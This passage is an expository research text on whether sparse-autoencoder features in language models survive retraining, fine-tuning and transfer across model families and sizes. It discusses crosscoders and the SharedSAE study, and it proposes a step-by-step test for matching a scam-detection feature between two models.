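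A feature can have a convincing label and still not reappear when the SAE is retrained. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 whose weights were random rather than learned. Automatic labels for the features could still score highly, but very few of the features were stable across seeds. Retraining with a new seed can therefore catch problems that checking labels may miss.

### Further training of the model

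Further training can change a feature's effect without changing its direction. Sun and colleagues steered the base and instruct versions of a Gemma model with the same feature, which made only the instruct version more likely to agree with wrong answers. Anthropic likewise found that the effects of individual features often changed during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Someone who has tested a flattery feature in a base model would therefore need to repeat the steering test in the assistant trained from it.

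Researchers often study such changes with a crosscoder, an SAE that learns one dictionary for two or more models at once. Each feature has a single index but a separate vector in each model. If a feature's vector is close to zero in one model, the feature mainly belongs to the other. Researchers have mostly used crosscoders to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. Such a comparison could show whether a flattery feature existed before fine-tuning or appeared only during it.

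Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *SharedSAE* that features can survive fine-tuning. They trained one dictionary on four small base models, froze it, and then trained a new encoder and decoder to connect it to Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, whose base version was one of the four. The frozen dictionary explained slightly more of the instruct model's activations than a dictionary trained for that model alone. One of its features responds to positive descriptions, such as "a magnificent speaker". The instruct model's activations on this feature correlated at 0.84 to 0.91 with those of the original models.

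However, the new encoder had learned to imitate the original models' choice of features, so some agreement is unsurprising. Average reconstruction quality is also weak evidence about rare features, such as one for scams. And the texts came from educational web pages rather than conversations with an assistant, where fine-tuning should change a model most.

### Other model families and sizes

The four base models in the SharedSAE study are versions of Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma, each from a different developer. The researchers also trained a separate dictionary for each model and measured how well the activations of features in one dictionary correlated with those of their best matches in another. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two activations rise and fall together perfectly.

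| Comparison | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Separate dictionaries, different models | 0.45 |
| Separate dictionaries, same model, different seeds | 0.77 |
| One dictionary shared by four models | about 0.8 |

The comparison between seeds gives an approximate ceiling on the correlation that matching separate dictionaries can show. Some of the gap between 0.45 and 1 comes from the randomness of training SAEs, not from differences between the models. Training a shared dictionary raises the correlation, but partly because the training rewards a common set of features.

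Other results suggest that the shared features also have similar meanings. For 90 of them, chosen partly for their high correlations, the researchers labeled each model's version separately, using the texts that activated it most, and then compared the labels. In 88 cases, all four labels named the same concept. According to Ghosh and colleagues, an earlier study by Lan and colleagues found that SAE features span similar spaces even across different language models.

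The features' effects on output matched less closely across models. Ognev and colleagues tried steering all four models with 12 shared features. At a moderate strength, this raised the share of texts containing the concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, while random features changed it by at most 4 points. At twice that strength, steering worked in all four models with features for rock layers and for text in capitals, and in three models with features for war reporting and religion. Features for specific tokens, such as the names of months, didn't steer any model at any strength. Similarly, a scam feature that responds mainly to words such as "barrister" might activate on scams in every model without making any of them write one.

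The team also searched the shared dictionary for 13 kinds of concept from earlier research, using eight pairs of matched texts for each. They describe six features that passed all their checks, none of which concerns scams, flattery or manipulation. They found one of the six by searching for moral wrongdoing and distress, but it responds to unpleasantness in general, including words such as "harsh" and "terrible". A search for manipulation could also find a feature for general unpleasantness instead, because descriptions of manipulation are usually unpleasant.

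Some features may occur mainly in one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, modified the crosscoder to isolate such features and applied it to models with different architectures. They found features for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in two models based on Qwen, American exceptionalism in a Llama model, and refusal on copyright grounds in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. These plausibly reflect choices about data or training. Developers also differ in how they train models to avoid flattery and fraud, so features for these could differ between models.

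The models in the SharedSAE study all have between 1 billion and 2 billion parameters, so the results don't show what happens as a model grows. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 is well suited to that question because it covers Gemma 3 models of several sizes. For example, someone could search the smaller models for counterparts to the phishing feature that Neuronpedia lists for Gemma 3 27B. It would be worth checking how Google DeepMind initialized these SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from its team that all the SAEs in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which may have made features in neighboring layers look more alike.

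None of these studies tracks a scam, flattery or manipulation feature across model sizes, so they provide only indirect evidence about such features. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that models of several sizes separate agreement from praise in similar ways, but they derived new directions for each model from labeled examples. This suggests that models of different sizes represent similar distinctions, but not that an SAE would find the same features in each.

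### A matching test for a scam feature

To check whether a scam feature in model A has a counterpart in model B, one could proceed as follows:

1. Collect several kinds of scam, honest messages that resemble them, and ordinary text.
2. Run both models on the same texts. Models may split text into tokens differently, so compare them only at points where both have just read exactly the same words.
3. Record the scam feature's activation in model A and the activation of every feature in model B, and calculate the correlations.
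4. Keep the best few candidates and measure their correlations again on new texts.
5. Label each candidate from its own most activating texts, without looking at the label from model A.
6. Steer each model with its own feature at several comparable strengths, and do the same with random directions.

The fourth step is necessary because a search through many features will find some good matches by chance. With 16,384 unrelated features and only 100 texts, the highest correlation would be nearly 0.4 if activations were roughly normally distributed. As a further check, one could search model A for the best match to the top candidate from model B and see whether it is the original feature.

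The choice of texts matters just as much, as an example with invented activations shows.

| Text | Feature in model A | Candidate 1 in model B | Candidate 2 in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery scam | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Romance scam | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Invoice fraud | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Genuine urgent warning | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Genuine invoice | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Candidates 1 and 2 have almost the same correlation with the original feature (0.73 and 0.74), but candidate 1 misses invoice fraud, perhaps because of absorption, while candidate 2 would raise a false alarm about a bank's genuine urgent warning. If the collection didn't include that warning, candidate 2 would look like an excellent match, with a correlation of 0.99.

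If absorption is the problem, a feature in model A may best match several features in model B combined. One could add an invoice fraud feature to candidate 1 and test whether their sum tracks the original. Allowing sums also makes a chance match more likely, so the sum would need a separate check on new texts.

Steering then tests whether the counterpart has the same effect. Suppose turning up the feature makes model A write scams, while turning up its counterpart makes model B write warnings about scams. The two features would activate on the same texts, so a filter for incoming email might work with either. But the effect of turning down the feature in model A would not reliably predict the effect of turning down its counterpart in model B.
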